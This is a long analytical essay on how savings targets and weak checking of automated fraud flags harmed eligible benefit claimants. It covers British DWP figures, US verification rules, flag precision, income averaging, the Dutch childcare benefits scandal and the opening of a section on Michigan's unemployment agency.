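# How pressure to find benefit fraud quickly leads government agencies to under-check automated results

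## How a fraud flag becomes a decision and why an agency may gain by not checking it

Governments pay pensions, unemployment insurance, housing support, disability benefits and family allowances to millions of people, and part of the money goes to people who have no right to it. Some claimants lie about their income or about who lives with them. Others forget to report a new job, and now and then an official makes the mistake. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits to about 24.3 million people. By the estimate in DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), it overpaid £9.9 billion in the financial year ending 2026, or 3.2% of benefit spending. Fraud made up 2.2% of spending, claimants' errors 0.6% and the department's own errors 0.4%. American auditors use a wider term, improper payment, for any payment that should not have gone out or that was the wrong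 amount, whatever the cause. The definition in GAO's *Improper Payments and Fraud* also covers money that an agency owed and failed to pay. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

Staff cannot re-interview every claimant, so agencies use computers to select claims for review. A data match compares benefit records with another list, such as a payroll, and finds entries that seem to conflict. A risk score ranks claims by features associated with past errors. An automated rule might select every claim that shares a bank account with another. Each method produces a flag, an automated result that marks a claim as possibly fraudulent or wrong.

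A fraud flag gives an agency a reason to investigate. To take money away, the agency needs a determination, which is its formal decision that the claimant is ineligible, owes money or committed fraud. When an agency makes determinations without checking whether the flags were right, some people who were entitled to every payment lose their benefit or receive a bill for it. An agency can have its own reasons for not looking for these wrongful determinations.

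### From the match to the debt

Suppose a woman in an American state loses her job in March and draws unemployment benefit. In May the state's computer compares its list of claimants with the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database of people whom employers have reported hiring, and finds her name in both. This could happen because she went back to work and kept claiming, but also because she accepted a job that starts in June, or turned a job down after the employer had reported hiring her.

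The US Department of Labor set out what should happen next in *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015), which reminded states of the conditions attached to their federal grants. The first step is the upfront check, in which staff look at the flag, or compare it with a second source, before the agency contacts the claimant or stops payment. The state should check that the information looks valid and bears on her eligibility. It must then verify the match. *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights*, the department's answers to states' questions, says that a second database is not enough and that the information must come from a different kind of source, such as the employer or the claimant. Staff therefore ask the employer what she earned in each week, tell her what the match turned up and give her time to respond. If the employer's account conflicts with hers, staff must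 go back to her and let her rebut it.

Her payments continue in the meantime. The state has until the end of the week after it spotted the problem, ten days at most, to find her ineligible. Otherwise it pays her. The determination must be in writing and include the facts, the reason, the legal basis and how to appeal. The state can start recovering the money only after that. If she appeals, an impartial tribunal hears her case.

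An agency can skip almost any of these steps. It can accept the match as true without calling the employer. It can also stop payments before investigating. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) mentions that, until shortly before the article, DWP routinely suspended claims flagged by its machine-learning detector, and that it stopped after complaints from claimants and politicians. Or an agency can send one letter to an old address and treat the lack of a reply as an admission of fraud. The US Department of Labor lets a state stop further payments to someone who does not reply, provided the state warned her, but her silence does not show whether she was entitled to the payments she already received.

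An agency can also let the computer issue the determination without an official deciding the case, a practice known as auto-adjudication. The department allows this only for overpayments that don't involve fraud, and only when the claimant had proper notice but did not answer and the employer's information settles the amount. A finding of fraud depends on intent and credibility, so staff must make it. The Cabinet Office's *National Fraud Initiative Privacy Notice* sets a similar rule for the British government's largest matching exercise. It tells participating bodies to assume neither fraud nor error until a person has investigated the match.

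Some shortcuts in checking are sound. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) skips independent verification for matches with three other federal agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, under the rules in its *Interface Operations and Related Issues* (1997). Its system then adjusts the benefit automatically. The exemption covers only data that show who receives a federal benefit and how much, and an internal board must first find high confidence in the data's accuracy. An agency's record of its own payments is very strong evidence. An employer's report of a quarter's wages is much weaker evidence of what someone earned in a particular week.

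Officials can also complete a required review without checking the result. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's result over contrary evidence, or without looking for any. An official affected by it might open the file, see a high score and click "confirm". In *Bias in the Loop*, an article on fraud detection in US federal agencies, Ugale (2026) treats over-reliance on risk scores as a predictable feature of how people decide under pressure, and asks agencies to design for it. Because automation bias can occur without any reward, the fact that officials confirmed flags without checking them is not enough to show that an incentive was the cause.

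People can still appeal at the end of this process, but only those who open the letter, understand it and have the courage to challenge the decision will do so. Relying on appeals also shifts the work of checking from the agency to them.

### A good tool can still produce mostly wrong flags

Take an invented benefit with 1,000,000 claims, of which 1% are ineligible. The agency buys a tool that catches 90% of the ineligible claims and wrongly flags only 5% of the rest. There are 10,000 ineligible claims, and the tool flags 9,000 of them. There are 990,000 eligible claims, and the tool flags 49,500 of those. Precision, the share of flagged claims that turn out to be ineligible or fraudulent, is then

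9,000 / (9,000 + 49,500) ≈ 15%.

The other 85% are false positives, flags on claims that are correct. "Catches 90%" means that the tool flags 90% of ineligible claimants, not that a flagged claimant is 90% likely to be cheating. The eligible group is 99 times the size of the ineligible one, so a small error rate in the first group produces more flags than a high hit rate in the second.

The tool is still useful because a flagged claim is about fifteen times as likely to be ineligible as a claim drawn at random. This greatly helps investigators decide which claims to check first, but it is a very poor reason to stop someone's payments.

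Precision depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of claims are ineligible. If the share is 7% and nothing else changes, precision rises to about 58%. Real programmes vary at least this much. DWP's latest reviews found that 7.0% of claimants on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, did not meet the eligibility criteria. On the State Pension, it overpaid only 2 claims in 100, not counting errors of 10p a week or less. A tool can therefore lose most of its precision, even if its code stays the same, when an agency moves it to another benefit or keeps using it after the fraudsters have left.

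One such tool is a DWP risk score for Housing Benefit, which helps tenants with rent. The score weighs characteristics such as age, number of children and type of tenancy. In the pilot, 64% of the claims it marked as high risk were being paid the wrong amount. The Guardian, using figures that a campaign group had obtained, reported that the share was 37%, then 34%, then 37% over three years of actual use. Council staff reviewed these claims before changing them, so the 200,000 or so people with correct claims faced questions and paperwork but, as far as the figures show, kept their benefit. The fruitless reviews cost about £4.4 million, or around £22 each. The programme still made money, returning £2.71 for every pound spent on reviews in 2021–22.

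So a tool that is wrong two times in three can cover its costs even if staff check every flag. It is also hard to argue that this check was unaffordable at £22 a review. But harder cases will cost more, and a few hundred thousand reviews would cost millions of pounds even at £22 each.

Some flags are wrong because of how the agency calculates income. Income averaging spreads income reported for a long period evenly over shorter benefit periods. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a man earns 26,000 between January and June, which is 2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. He then loses the job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. The tax record shows 26,000 for the year, so averaging gives him an income of 1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which he earned nothing.

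Suppose the benefit is 600 a fortnight, reduced by 50 for every 100 earned above 200. He is entitled to the full 600 while out of work. Using his averaged earnings, the computer reduces this to 200, so it calculates an overpayment of 400 in each fortnight and a total debt of 5,200, although he owes nothing. The errors don't cancel out, because averaging understates his income only in the months when he had a salary and claimed no benefit. The method is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year, but people who move on and off benefits tend to have uneven earnings. Australia's Robodebt scheme used this calculation on a national scale.

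A few payslips would expose the mistake, but gathering them takes staff time. US guidance rules out most uses of this shortcut. If a state knows only someone's quarterly earnings, and neither the employer nor the claimant supplies the weekly amounts, the US Department of Labor considers the evidence insufficient to establish an overpayment. A state may spread earnings over a pay period of up to a month, but only after asking both the employer and the claimant a second time, and it must give the claimant a chance to rebut the result.

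### What the agency's own count rewards

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agency has 1,000 flags, of which 400 are right and 600 are for people who are eligible. If the agency checks every flag perfectly, it issues 400 determinations, all of which stand, and reports 400 successes. If it checks nothing, it issues 1,000 determinations. Say a quarter of the 600 eligible people appeal and win, and the rest don't appeal. The agency then loses 150 determinations and reports 850 successes, 450 of which are wrongful.

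On paper, the careless agency did more than twice as well, and it saved the cost of checking. It can also report that 85% of its determinations survived. Its reversal rate, the share of reviewed or appealed determinations that are overturned, looks much worse, since every appeal by an eligible person in this example succeeded. But a reversal rate describes only the cases reviewed, so critics can correctly say that everyone who complains wins while the agency correctly says that hardly anyone complains.

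Better access to appeals narrows the gap, but the careless agency reports 1,000 successes minus the people who win, and that stays above 400 until all 600 have appealed. Removing the advantage requires a penalty for reversals. If a quarter appeal, each reversal would have to take another three successes off the agency's count, since 850 minus 3 × 150 is 400. If only a tenth appeal, it would have to take off nine. These figures leave out what the agency saves by not checking, which states have long thought considerable. GAO's *Computer Matching Act*, a review of the American verification and notice rules soon after Congress passed them, reports that more than half the states had put the rules into practice by June 1990, and that they expected the rules to be costly and hoped Congress would amend them.

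*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the economics behind this. It models an employee who divides effort among several tasks. The employer cannot see the effort, only noisy measures of the results, and pays a fixed wage plus a rate on those measures. In the paper's main case, the employee's cost depends only on the total effort across all tasks.

A two-task version for a benefits office takes one line. Let *r* be the effort an official spends on recovering money and *c* the effort spent on checking flags. Recoveries earn a rate *a*, and nobody measures checking. Leaving risk aside, the official's payoff is

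fixed wage + *a* × *r* − cost(*r* + *c*).

An official who moves an hour from checking to recovery works the same total hours and earns *a* more. The same is true of every further hour moved, so any *a* above zero, however small, gives the official a financial reason to stop checking altogether. If *a* is zero, the official has no financial reason to favour either task and can divide the day as the job requires.

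Holmstrom and Milgrom give the examples of teachers paid by test scores, who may neglect students' curiosity and writing, and factory workers paid by the piece, who may let quality slip or wear out the machines. They show more generally that the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for any task that competes with it for effort. Sometimes the best contract is a flat wage, even when good measures of output exist. They also consider how to divide tasks between jobs. If one person recovers money and another checks the flags, rewarding recovery no longer draws effort away from checking.

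The model describes a paid individual, and the one-line version leaves out conscience, although real caseworkers often check things because they think they should. An agency has to worry about its budget, its minister and the newspapers, so applying the result to it assumes that a savings target or penalty income motivates managers roughly as a bonus motivates a salesman. That seems plausible, but the theorem does not establish it for any particular agency.

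### Ministers see overpayments far better than wrongful determinations

Measuring wrongful determinations as carefully as fraud could correct the count. Britain measures the two with very different care, and it measures overpayments more thoroughly than most of this subject would suggest.

Every year DWP staff review a random sample of claims, 13,043 in the latest round, and the results go into the department's accounts, which the National Audit Office (NAO) audits. The overpayments are so large that the auditor qualifies his opinion, meaning he formally declines to certify part of the spending as regular. According to the NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, 2024–25 was the 37th year in which this had happened. The auditor also qualified the 2025–26 accounts (NAO, 2026).

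Members of Parliament keep pressing DWP to reduce fraud and error. In April 2026 DWP rejected the Public Accounts Committee's call for a "more stretching ambition" (Dunton, 2026, *DWP rejects call for ‘more ambitious’ fraud and error reduction target*). By the end of June a minister had told the Commons of a new ambition to cut the overpayment rate to 2.8% by 2028–29 (Hansard, 2026, *Social Security*).

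A claimant whose benefit DWP wrongly stops is much harder to find in these statistics, because the sample comes from claims in payment. DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) lists 483 sampled claims that reviewers set aside because payment had ceased, was suspended or was not being made. DWP attributes most of these to people losing entitlement or changing benefits between sampling and review, but the procedure would drop a wrongly stopped claim in the same way.

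DWP has tried to estimate what it misses by leaving out refused claims. For Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, the estimate is £8.4 million if refused claims contain errors at the same rate as the claims it measures. If every refused claimant appealed and won as often as those who do appeal, the estimate would be £304.8 million. DWP considers the second scenario implausible and the overall effect negligible. It may well be right about the money, but the exercise does not count the people affected, and DWP had no appeals data to run the full test for Universal Credit.

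Some wrongly stopped claims can enter the statistics as fraud. These estimates require only a suspicion of intent, and when a claimant stops cooperating after the first contact, DWP ends the claim and records fraud. It assumes that a fraudster would rather disappear than be interviewed. That must often be true, but people also fail to respond because they are ill or frightened of official letters. Until recently, when such people reclaimed Universal Credit, DWP restored their payments without further checks and left the assumed fraud in the figures. It now asks returning claimants for the missing evidence and removes the fraud from the figures if they supply it. This change reduced the Universal Credit fraud estimate for the year ending 2025 by £130 million, about 2% of that benefit's overpayments.

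This can happen without anyone hiding anything. Ministers see overpayments as a single national total with an auditor's opinion attached, while wrongful determinations reach them, if at all, as separate appeals decided months apart in different tribunals.

### Money already paid is hard to recover

Agencies have a good argument for acting fast, because overpaid money is hard to recover. DWP overpaid £9.9 billion in the year ending 2026 and recovered about £1.2 billion, some of which probably relates to earlier years. Recovery was worse in the United States after the pandemic. The Washington Times (2026) reported GAO's estimate that fraud took as much as $135 billion of some $800 billion in assistance such as enhanced unemployment benefits. A GAO official told the paper that, despite thousands of criminal cases and repayment agreements, the government had collected only "cents on the dollar".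 When a gang claims under stolen names, the agency has nobody to recover the money from. GAO therefore urges agencies to concentrate on prevention, and many now use pre-payment review, which means screening claims before paying them.

Delay therefore costs the agency money, but stopping payment leaves eligible claimants without money they are owed. The invented tool described earlier produced 9,000 correct flags and 49,500 false ones. If the benefit is 200 a week and a proper check takes three weeks, suspending every flagged claim on the first day keeps 5.4 million from ineligible claimants but also withholds 29.7 million from eligible ones. The second sum has little effect on the agency's budget because the agency pays it later as arrears, but the households have to find three weeks' rent and food from somewhere else.

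If the flag's precision were 85% instead of 15%, stopping payments immediately would be better than waiting. A flag that picks out several hundred claims paying into one bank account might well be that precise, and an agency that kept paying them for three weeks while it wrote to the claimants would deserve criticism. The case for an immediate stop therefore depends on how precise the flag is and how quickly staff can resolve it. An agency can shorten the wait by hiring people to do the checks, but that brings back the cost it hoped to avoid.

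Agencies also sometimes use the argument from speed to justify more than it supports. It is a reason to hold back the next payment, but hardly a reason to send someone an unchecked bill for benefits they received two years ago. That money has already gone, and spending another three weeks asking for payslips will not make it much harder to recover.

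## The Netherlands: childcare benefit controls that had to pay for themselves

The Dutch childcare allowance helps working parents pay for nurseries and childminders. The Benefits department of the Dutch tax administration pays it as an advance, based on the income and hours of care that parents expect, and works out the final amount after the year ends. Parents who received too much must pay back the difference, so late bills were part of the scheme's design. *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (Leijten and Van Huffelen, 2020), in which the state secretary (junior minister) Alexandra van Huffelen answers questions from the Socialist MP Renske Leijten, describes the scale of this work in 2013. The department paid about 9 million benefits of four kinds, worth some €12 billion a year. It had to award an advance within eight weeks, before it could check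 the claim, and the correction could follow up to two years after the payment.

The lower house of the Dutch parliament has held two inquiries into what went wrong. The House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) deals mainly with what ministers and senior officials knew. The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), whose title means "blind to people and the law", is about why it happened and goes much further into the money. (Tweede Kamer is the chamber's Dutch name.)

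### A missing signature could cost a year's allowance

Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If the department found that they had paid only some of their share, or that a signature was missing, it reclaimed the whole year's allowance, even though the parents had already spent the money on childcare. The Dutch call this the "all or nothing" approach, and pages 20 to 22 of the 2020 report trace its origins.

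An invented family has childcare costs of €20,000 and an allowance that covers 90% of them. It receives €18,000 and should pay the other €2,000, but pays only €1,500. Under a proportionate settlement, the family would keep 90% of the €19,500 it can account for, or €17,550, and repay €450. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it must repay the full €18,000. The allowance rises as income falls, so the poorest parents generally faced the largest bills.

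The law did not explicitly require the department to set the allowance at zero when parents had not paid their share. In 2009 the department asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could do so. He advised judging each case on its merits and thought a partial award was possible, but called the strict reading "arguable". The department chose the strict reading because it believed it was dealing with fraudsters. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted that choice and did not end the practice until October 2019. Ministers could have softened the rule through legislation at any time. In 2004 the Council's advisory branch had recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases, but the cabinet refused, in effect because exceptions would disrupt a department that was meant to work mechanically.

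Officials could make a debt much harder to repay by labelling it the result of malice or gross negligence. Parents with this label had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, which for the invented family means €750 a month. If they failed, the tax administration could take their car or force the sale of their home. Other parents could ask for a personal repayment plan, with instalments that matched their means for two years. Between 2012 and 2019 officials applied the label to some 25,000 to 35,000 people. According to the House of Representatives, a later random check found it unjustified in 94% of cases by present-day criteria. The check also counted cases where officials had failed to record a proper reason or to tell the parents the grounds, so the figure does not mean that 94% of those people were honest. But where officials could not produce their reasons for treating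 someone as a fraudster, they had plainly not checked the case carefully.

### A fraud with other benefits set off the new controls

On 21 April 2013 the television programme *Brandpunt* reported that a Bulgarian gang was using fake addresses to collect Dutch housing benefit and healthcare allowance. This scandal did the most to harden the controls, although it did not involve childcare. The gang took advantage of the fact that all these benefits, including the childcare allowance, were paid before claims were checked. The childcare allowance also had problems of its own. When Frans Weekers became state secretary for finance in 2010, his briefing file described it as prone to fraud and noted that government auditors had complained for years about how much fraud and uncertainty there was.

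Weekers now went to the department with two senior tax officials and told the staff that enough was enough. He wrote to parliament that the department would do more checks before paying, so honest claimants might have to wait longer for their money. In June the cabinet set up an anti-fraud committee of ministers under the prime minister, Mark Rutte.

Moving the checks forward was reasonable. As Van Huffelen later argued, if the department corrects a parent's advance before paying it, the parent does not face a large debt two years later. It was harder to settle who would pay for the extra staff.

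### The savings had to cover the cost

The ministries settled on a business case, a funding agreement in which the money that a control recovers or saves has to cover its costs. The 2024 report describes how this came about (pp. 291–294). In June 2013, the finance ministry's budget inspectorate asked for extra revenue from fighting fraud. The minutes of a meeting of anti-fraud managers on 22 July record that the cabinet was still looking for money and that one manager urged colleagues to propose business cases. The agreement was ready by the end of the summer.

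The plan cost €33 million a year. The Ministry of Social Affairs paid €16.5 million from its budget for childcare allowance, and the Ministry of the Interior paid the same amount from its budget for housing benefit. The Benefits department received €25 million, and the other €8 million went to the population register, the government's digital login service and the municipalities that help to spot fraud. Between April 2014 and 2016, the department hired about 100 full-time staff and set up four teams for intensive checks on individual claimants. The plan also involved spending on information systems while the tax administration was under orders to make cuts.

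In return, the two paying ministries expected to save at least as much on benefits as they had put in. According to Leijten and Van Huffelen (2020), in *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Minister-President*, the tax administration would compensate the ministries for the difference if the savings fell below €33 million a year. The department reported its results to them from 2014 to 2018, against a target of €25 million a year. The finance ministry had negotiated the deal with the other two ministries, and the Interior ministry's published budget for 2014 mentions it. Van Huffelen also confirmed that this way of funding the checks was not based on scientific advice.

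The government had set savings targets for childcare fraud controls before the deal. The 2010 coalition agreement counted on €180 million in savings from fighting benefit fraud before the controls had produced them. In 2011 the tax administration estimated that it could find €10 million a year in childcare allowance. That left the total short, so officials raised the figure to €25 million under pressure from the finance ministry and the prime minister's ministry. The Tweede Kamer found no evidence for the higher figure. Several witnesses told the earlier inquiry that this target had little effect on childcare allowance, and Lodewijk Asscher, then minister of social affairs, recalled having far bigger problems in 2013 than €25 million. The business case mattered more to the department than the target did, because the department had to report the yield every year.

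### What the department could count

How the department measured the yield affects the whole argument about incentives, and it is less obvious than it sounds. Leijten and Van Huffelen give the rules. The department counted only advances that it stopped before paying them. It assumed that without the new checks it would have discovered the mistake at the final settlement and asked for the money back, and then estimated how much of that money it would never have collected. For each corrected claim, the yield was therefore

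monthly overpayment × months left in the year × share that the department would have failed to collect.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a parent's advance is €500 a month too high and the department would fail to collect a fifth of the excess. If staff correct the advance at the end of January, eleven months remain and the yield is €1,100. The same correction at the end of October yields €200, although it may also prevent a wrong advance for the whole following year. The department eventually concluded that this rule created a wrong incentive because it made checks early in the year look more valuable than they were.

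The department also counted only payment reductions toward the yield. In about 8% of the applications and changes it selected as high risk, the amount turned out to be too low, so staff raised the payment. The department did not subtract these increases from the yield, so officials were not penalized for finding that a parent was entitled to more, but the department got no credit for it either.

Preventing mistakes also lowers the measured yield. When the department informs parents better or blocks errors at the application stage, there is less to correct. Hans van der Vlist, a former head of the tax administration's criminal investigators, told the 2024 inquiry that this was exactly the wrong way round, because people who improve supervision get into trouble for it. The Dutch employee insurance agency UWV, which had its own business case from 2013, had the same problem. It expected a net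 €43 million from tighter checks, but then wage data began to reach its systems automatically. Claimants had fewer chances to misreport their income, which made it harder for the agency to produce the promised money.

### In 2018 the department moved staff from objections to checks

By September 2018 the Benefits department had not found enough to reach its €25 million target. It told the ministries that it would miss the target, and that one reason was that the applications it selected led to a correction less often than before. The managers decided on 2,000 additional checks, although an agency concerned only with accuracy would have taken this decline as a reason to check fewer people or to select them better.

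The department selected applications to check from a category called "high allowance, high risk", which contained everyone who received more than €20,000 a year. It had borrowed the rule from value-added tax control, where it makes sense to check large claims first. In childcare allowance, the largest payments go to people with low incomes and a lot of childcare, so the rule led inspectors to check the poorest parents. Monique van de Bospoort, the manager responsible, explained the choice under oath by saying that any group contains some incorrect applications, and that taking them from this group gave a higher amount to report.

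The intensive teams didn't have enough people, so managers borrowed staff from the department that handled objections. In December 2018 Agaath Cleyndert, on her second day as director, had to postpone the department's answers to 1,950 objections by six weeks. The published statistics hardly show this delay, because a formal postponement extends the legal time limit. In 2018 the department settled 94% of objections to final awards within that limit.

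The Tweede Kamer adds that the delay helped the business case by pushing the reversal of wrongful repayment demands into the next year. This is hard to reconcile with Van Huffelen's account, in which repayment demands never counted towards the yield, so the delay could have helped the figures only where parents were objecting to a stopped advance. Whichever account is right, the transfer of staff is the best-documented case in the Dutch record of an agency giving up a check on its own decisions to meet a financial target.

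The managers already wanted to drop the business case, but they needed the ministries' permission. Van de Bospoort testified that they expected an easier conversation if they had met the figure that year too. Ministry officials agreed to stop measuring the yield in early 2019.

### A risk model built over a long weekend

The new teams worked mainly on applications that a risk classification model had selected. The department had been planning such a tool since 2012 and had hired the consultancy Deloitte to help design it. Managers approved a pilot on 16 April 2013. The *Brandpunt* broadcast aired five days later, and on 25 April senior officials decided to speed up the pilot. Staff developed the model, tested it and put it into use between 27 and 30 April. Paul Veringmeier, who led the team, told the Tweede Kamer that they had written no functional design and had not assessed the model's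 effects on privacy.

The model compared new applications with earlier ones that staff had found to be correct or incorrect, and estimated the risk using several dozen indicators that experienced staff had proposed from their own work. The indicators for housing benefit included how often the applicant had moved, the living space per person, whether the rent was divisible by ten, and whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Those for childcare allowance included income, being single and the age of the applicant's citizen service number. A Dutch-born citizen normally gets this number at birth, so a number much younger than its holder suggests that the holder immigrated.

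In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that using nationality in the model was improper and discriminatory, at least from March 2016 to October 2018. An official had already included nationality in a points system sketched in a July 2010 memo. In the part reproduced on page 244 of the 2024 report, a foreign nationality added 10 points, Nigerian or Dominican nationality added 30, and having assets subtracted 50. This was an example for an earlier selection method, not the code of the later model, but it gives some idea of what the department's specialists considered suspicious in a claimant.

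A high score sent the application to staff for a manual check, and they could ask the parent for more documents. It did not stop the allowance by itself, and the business case paid for more manual checking. The weakness was that staff examined the parent's paperwork for faults, which were easy to find in a benefit with so many conditions. Nobody had tested whether the indicators were valid, and a fault in the paperwork of someone with a high score does not show that the score was measuring fraud.

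The model was originally meant to find applications likely to contain errors, but the department then used it to fight fraud. The committee found that the aims of the analysis had never been set out clearly and that staff interpreted and applied the results in different ways. It also described a feedback loop in which the model kept selecting people with low incomes, single mothers and people of non-Dutch origin. If inspectors look hardest at one group, they will find most of their errors there, and a model that learns from those findings will select that group again.

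### CAF went after childcare agencies through their customers

A different part of the tax administration produced the cases that first made the scandal public. In August 2013 senior officials set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) to tackle "facilitators", people who organise fraud on behalf of others. CAF started from tips by tax staff or municipal health inspectors about a childcare agency, rather than from a risk score, and it visited the agency and its childminders. It had no power to stop benefits, but it could pass its suspicions to the Benefits department, which stopped the payments.

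Until mid-2016 the department often stopped the allowance of every parent who used a suspected agency, unless the parent sent in a large amount of evidence before a set date. Early in 2014 managers also agreed to lower the threshold for stopping payment from serious doubt to reasonable doubt. Officials talked of customer lists on which 80% of people were bad and 20% good, but had no data for either number. The head of the tax administration still accepted the approach.

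The best-known investigation, CAF 11, concerned a childminding agency called Dadim. The House of Representatives sets out the sequence on page 50. Health inspectors had reported concerns in 2011, and CAF visited childminders sixteen times in late 2013. On 10 April 2014, the Benefits department decided to stop the allowances of about 302 parents. CAF did not inspect the agency itself until late May, and tax investigators and prosecutors then concluded that there was no evidence of fraud at Dadim. The department kept treating the parents as potential fraudsters. In March 2017, its own legal coordinator recommended compensating them, but the managers did not follow the advice.

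CAF harmed parents by cutting off whole groups because of a suspicion about somebody else. The risk model led to repeated checks on people because of their income, family situation or origin. Under either method, once an inspector found a fault, the all-or-nothing rule left the parent with a debt for the whole year. The department also shared risk scores with CAF, and from February 2014 it used CAF's files to select new claims. A parent could therefore come under suspicion through both, but a high computer score was not why the 302 parents in CAF 11 lost their allowance.

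### How much the incentive explains

The harshest criticism of the business case came from *Omzien in verwondering 2* (2020), the final report of the Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen, an advisory committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner. In a passage that the Tweede Kamer quotes on page 294, the report says that an individual official who has to top up his income from the fines he imposes is corrupt. It argues that funding an agency this way produces a form of "moral corruption", because the agency acquires an interest in cutting as many benefits as possible. Van Huffelen agreed with the criticism, and both parliamentary inquiries call the incentive perverse. The 2024 committee goes further, concluding in its summary that the proceeds led agencies to look for extra fraud even when there was none.

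Its chapter on the business cases makes the more careful claim that they reinforced an already hard policy, and the chronology supports this. In 2009, four years before the deal, the department was already blocking payments on the mere suspicion of fraud. It kept the blocked names in an outdated spreadsheet, so some parents received nothing for as long as four benefit years, even though they might have sent in the missing papers by then. An internal memo from the same year reported unrest among staff who could tell that something was wrong in particular cases but were not allowed to depart from their instructions. In its January 2011 supervision plan, the department announced that it would replace some upfront checks with appeals, questioning claimants less often in advance and leaving them to object afterwards more often. It gave efficiency and the wish to make people comply as reasons,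 and the controls did not yet have to meet a required yield.

Under the accounting rules, a demand that a parent repay money already received added nothing to the yield. The huge debts, which did the most damage, therefore did not help the business case. This also makes it harder to support the popular account that officials drove families into debt to reach their target. Extra checks may well have led to more of these debts, but stopping a payment in January would have improved the department's reported results more than reclaiming three years of childcare benefit from someone who could not pay.

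In the department's defence, Van Huffelen also pointed out that the yield did not appear in the management agreements or performance indicators within the tax administration, and that the department's own budget did not depend on it. Even in 2015 and 2018, when managers increased the number of risk-based checks to reach the expected yield, they checked only about 33,000 benefits, against the 40,000 to 200,000 a year forecast in the business case. These facts make it less likely that every inspector worked to a quota. But the managers who testified about 2018 had felt bound by the figure whatever their contracts said, and they changed what their staff did because of it.

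Law and courts explain far more of the damage. In late 2012, for example, Weekers agreed to ask customers of a childcare agency called De Appelbloesem only for the contributions they had failed to pay. Two days later the Council of State upheld a demand for full repayment from one such parent. His officials then advised him that he had no legal alternative, and he gave in. Money also had some influence, in a period of deep spending cuts, but the court ruling changed his decision.

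Parliament's role was more mixed than the reports' general conclusions suggest. It passed the benefits law without a hardship clause, and MPs from most parties spent years demanding tougher action on fraud. Yet in 2010 the House passed a motion asking the government to recover money from fraudulent childminding agencies instead of from parents who had acted in good faith. The responsible minister replied that parents were legally accountable for their applications and could sue the agency themselves, although in the De Appelbloesem case the agency was already bankrupt.

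The demand for a yield could affect how many people the department checked and whom it chose, but the size of the debt came from the rule. If the ministries had paid for the same teams without that demand, the department would probably have kept its staff on objections in 2018 and had less reason to search among the largest allowances. Parents with a missing signature would still have owed a full year's money, and CAF would still have cut off whole customer lists. With the same business case but a proportionate rule, inspectors hunting for faults would have sent many irritating letters and made fairly small corrections.

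### How many parents the state wronged

The number of victims depends on which wrong is being counted. The early figures covered single investigations. In March 2020 the tax news site Nextens reported that the Donner committee wanted the government to examine 22 more files to see whether another 1,800 parents had received biased treatment. The government later made compensation much more widely available, and 44,000 people received it.

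In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the parents compensated as victims of the childcare benefits scandal had not been victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises the investigation, which is based on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos.

| Date of figure | Number | What it counts | Source |
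|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | about 302 | parents whose allowance the department decided to stop in CAF 11 | House of Representatives |
| December 2019 | 280 of 287 | CAF 11 parents who had received compensation | House of Representatives |
| March 2020 | about 1,800 | further parents whose treatment the Donner committee wanted examined | Nextens |
| March 2020 | 25,000 to 35,000 | people whom officials labelled with malice or gross negligence, 2012–2019 | House of Representatives |
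| June 2026 | 44,000 | people who had received compensation | NL Times |
| June 2026 | at least 20,000 | compensated parents who were not victims, according to NRC's sources | NL Times |

The dispute is about whether compensated parents had received "stop letters". The government had decided that stopping an allowance without first sending such a letter was a sign of bias, because the parent had no chance to respond. According to NRC, many of the compensated parents had received the letters, and officials had warned about this from the start. The Government Audit Service confirmed in 2026 that records of the letters existed and saw no reason to doubt their accuracy. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's findings, but said it could not determine how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

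If NRC's figure is right, at most 24,000 of the 44,000 qualified under the government's own test, and the state paid at least €600 million to people who did not, since each received €30,000 or more. The 44,000 should therefore no longer be used as an estimate of the number of victims. But 24,000 is not a count of wrongful determinations either, because a letter shows only that a parent had a chance to send in documents. It does not show that the department was right to stop the payment, or that a parent who replied with one paper missing deserved to lose a whole year's allowance. Some of the other 20,000 may have lost their allowance in this way, while others may have owed the full amount, and only the individual files could show which.

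NRC's sources also said that senior officials and politicians blocked the use of the letter archive because they feared another accusation that the state was treating these parents unfairly. According to the sources, they assumed the archive was incomplete or irrelevant without examining it. The ministry says this assumption was widely shared at the time and that it chose to believe the parents. Public anger about fraud had pushed the tax administration in 2013 to distrust claimants on too little evidence. If NRC's sources are right, anger about that distrust led the same ministry seven years later to pay claimants without looking at the evidence it had.

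## Michigan: computer-made fraud findings and penalty income

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had a more direct financial interest in finding fraud than the Dutch department, whose demands for repayment from parents added nothing to the yield it had promised. Anyone the Michigan agency found to have committed fraud owed a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, and the penalties went into an account that helped pay for running the agency. From October 2013 to August 2015, a computer system issued many of these findings without an official deciding the case.

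### The state wanted more fraud findings from fewer staff

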